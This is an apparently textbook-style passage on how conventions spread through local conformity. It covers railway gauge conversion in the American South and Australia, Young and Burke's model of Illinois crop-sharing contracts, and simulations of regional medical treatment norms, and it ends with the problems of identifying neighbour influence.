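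In North America, growing long-distance traffic made breaks of gauge more expensive, and railway companies found ways to act together. Two American companies that used Stephenson's gauge paid much of the cost of a third rail on a connecting line through Ontario, completed in 1866. In 1869, the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio and narrowed them to a gauge its own trains could use.

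Railways in the South began changing gauge much as players switch strategies in models of best response. Lines on the edge of the region converted first, from 1881, which gave their neighbours more reason to follow. The remaining lines risked losing their connections to each other if they converted one at a time, so their managers agreed to convert together. They changed over 13,000 miles of track on 31 May and 1 June 1886. Deciding jointly removed the obstacle that keeps a cohesive group on its old option when members choose separately. The conversion was also cheap, at an estimated $150 a mile for track and equipment.

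Australia's railways also had to match their neighbours, but they did not settle on a single gauge. New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt 5 feet 3 inches in the early 1850s, then appointed a new engineer and changed to Stephenson's gauge. Removing the difference would have cost at most £20,000 in 1853. By 1913, the estimate was £12.1 million, and the governments could not agree on how to divide the cost. Private companies in North America could pay or take over their neighbours, which was much harder for separate governments. The ability to make joint decisions explains the contrast better than neighbourhood range does.

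### Crop-sharing contracts in Illinois

Under a crop-sharing contract, a tenant farms a landlord's land and keeps a fixed share of the crop. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, a working version of their 2001 article, studied 935 such contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. In the north of the state, 95 per cent of contracts gave the tenant half. In the south, 54 per cent gave two thirds, 31 per cent gave three fifths and 14 per cent gave half.

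Southern soil is poorer on average, so tenants there need a larger share to earn the same income. But contracts hardly differ within a county, even though soil differences can make the best farms nearly twice as productive as the worst. Most southern tenants receive more than northern tenants on equally good soil, despite lower wages in the south.

Young and Burke explain this with a form of logit choice. When landlords renew a contract, they are more likely to offer terms that bring them a higher return and that more of their neighbours use. Suppose all the possible shares are equally easy to agree on. The long-run probability of a pattern of contracts is then proportional to

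e^(β(r + γc)),

where r is the total income of the landlords, c is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract, γ is the value of conformity and β measures responsiveness, as before.

In their example, each farm has eight neighbours and produces a crop worth 85, 70 or 60, depending on its soil. The north has only good and medium soil, the south has only medium and poor, and tenants must earn at least 32. Without conformity, landlords would offer tenants 40 per cent of the crop on good soil, 50 on medium and 60 on poor. A single custom for the whole state would have to give tenants at least 60 per cent, because half the crop on poor soil is worth only 30, which is below the tenants' minimum.

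If the northern landlords instead offer 50 per cent, each of them gains 7 or 8.5, and only farms near the border between north and south fail to match some neighbours. The number of farms in the north rises in proportion to the population, but the number along the border rises only with the square root of the population. In a large state, the model therefore predicts two regional customs with an abrupt change between them, much as in Illinois.

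The model assumes local interaction, but the survey gives farms' locations only by county, so Young and Burke could not estimate the influence of neighbours directly. The map of contract terms could look much the same if landlords followed the usual terms in their whole region rather than those of their neighbours.

It is also unclear whether the custom is inferior. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, used data from over 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994. For each ten-point rise in soil quality, tenants earned about $5.60 more per acre, roughly 15 per cent of the median income per acre. Their crops were no larger than the better soil would explain, so they seem to have received income that landlords would otherwise have kept. Burke argues that the custom may still be efficient, because it saves both sides from difficult bargaining. Tenants on good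 land would lose from more flexible terms, so abandoning the custom together would not benefit everyone. Neither study follows a region as it moves from one custom to another.

### Regional medical practice

Patients with the same condition may receive different treatment depending on where they live. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2006), in *The Emergence of Local Norms in Networks*, suggest that neighbouring doctors influence one another, because they learn from each other or want to conform. Their example is a choice between drugs, which suit older patients better, and surgery, which suits younger ones.

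In their main simulations, each doctor has four neighbours on a lattice and sees one new patient per round. If the neighbours are evenly split, the doctor chooses the treatment that suits the patient. If at least three use the same treatment, the doctor uses it too, regardless of the patient. Older patients make up 70 per cent of patients in the east and 30 per cent in the west. The 1,600 doctors start with random choices, but soon almost everyone in the east uses drugs and almost everyone in the west uses surgery.

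Each regional norm suits most local patients but not the other 30 per cent, so it is not simply inferior, and it harms patients rather than the doctors, who are the players in the game. Lock-in is clearer when every doctor starts with the same treatment and that treatment is wrong for most patients in one region. The doctors did not leave this state during the simulation when the mistake rate was 1 per cent, but they moved fairly quickly to the regional pattern when it was 5 per cent.

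Burke and colleagues also placed doctors on a ring, each with two neighbours, and regional norms again emerged when doctors made occasional mistakes. In both arrangements, the norm depends on which type of patient is in the majority, so a small change in the local population can reverse it suddenly.

They cite their earlier work on cardiac care in Florida as evidence from real practice. Local norms there fitted the characteristics of each region's patients rather well. This supports the predicted link between patients and treatment, but it does not show how many colleagues influence a doctor or whether any of these norms is worse than the alternative.

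### Shared conditions and unseen payoffs

Neighbours often behave alike because they face similar conditions. If the doctors in this model ignored one another, 70 per cent of eastern patients and 30 per cent of western ones would still receive drugs, so the regional difference alone is not evidence of influence. Near-uniform treatment within a region would be evidence, but only if we knew that patients there differed in which treatment suited them. If drugs suited 98 per cent of them, independent doctors would treat patients as uniformly as doctors who followed their neighbours.

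The Illinois data are stronger in this respect because they include each farm's soil quality. But conformity alone does not reveal its range, since doctors who follow two neighbours, four neighbours or the average of their whole region can all produce the same map. Illinois landlords and tenants could also have taken advice from the same source, such as the state's agricultural extension service, which ran the 1995 survey so that it could advise local farmers better.

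Payoffs are hard to observe for a different reason. When nearly everyone uses one option, the results of the few who use the other show the loss from a mismatch, but not what the population would gain by switching together. In the upgrade game, for example, someone who adopts the new option alone earns 0, whether matching on it would earn 2 or only 0.5. Researchers can test typing speed separately because it does not depend on which keyboard other people use. They cannot test railway gauges this way. Puffert notes that cost records for broad-gauge lines are sparse, and that these lines carried different traffic and also paid for transfers at breaks of gauge.

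To isolate the influence of neighbours, we would need a case where some players' neighbours changed and nothing else did. The railways of the American South come closest. The Illinois Central converted its New Orleans line to standard gauge in 1881, a connecting railway followed in 1882, and a long-standing partner did so in 1885. But traffic between the South and other regions was growing over the same years, so these companies might have converted anyway.
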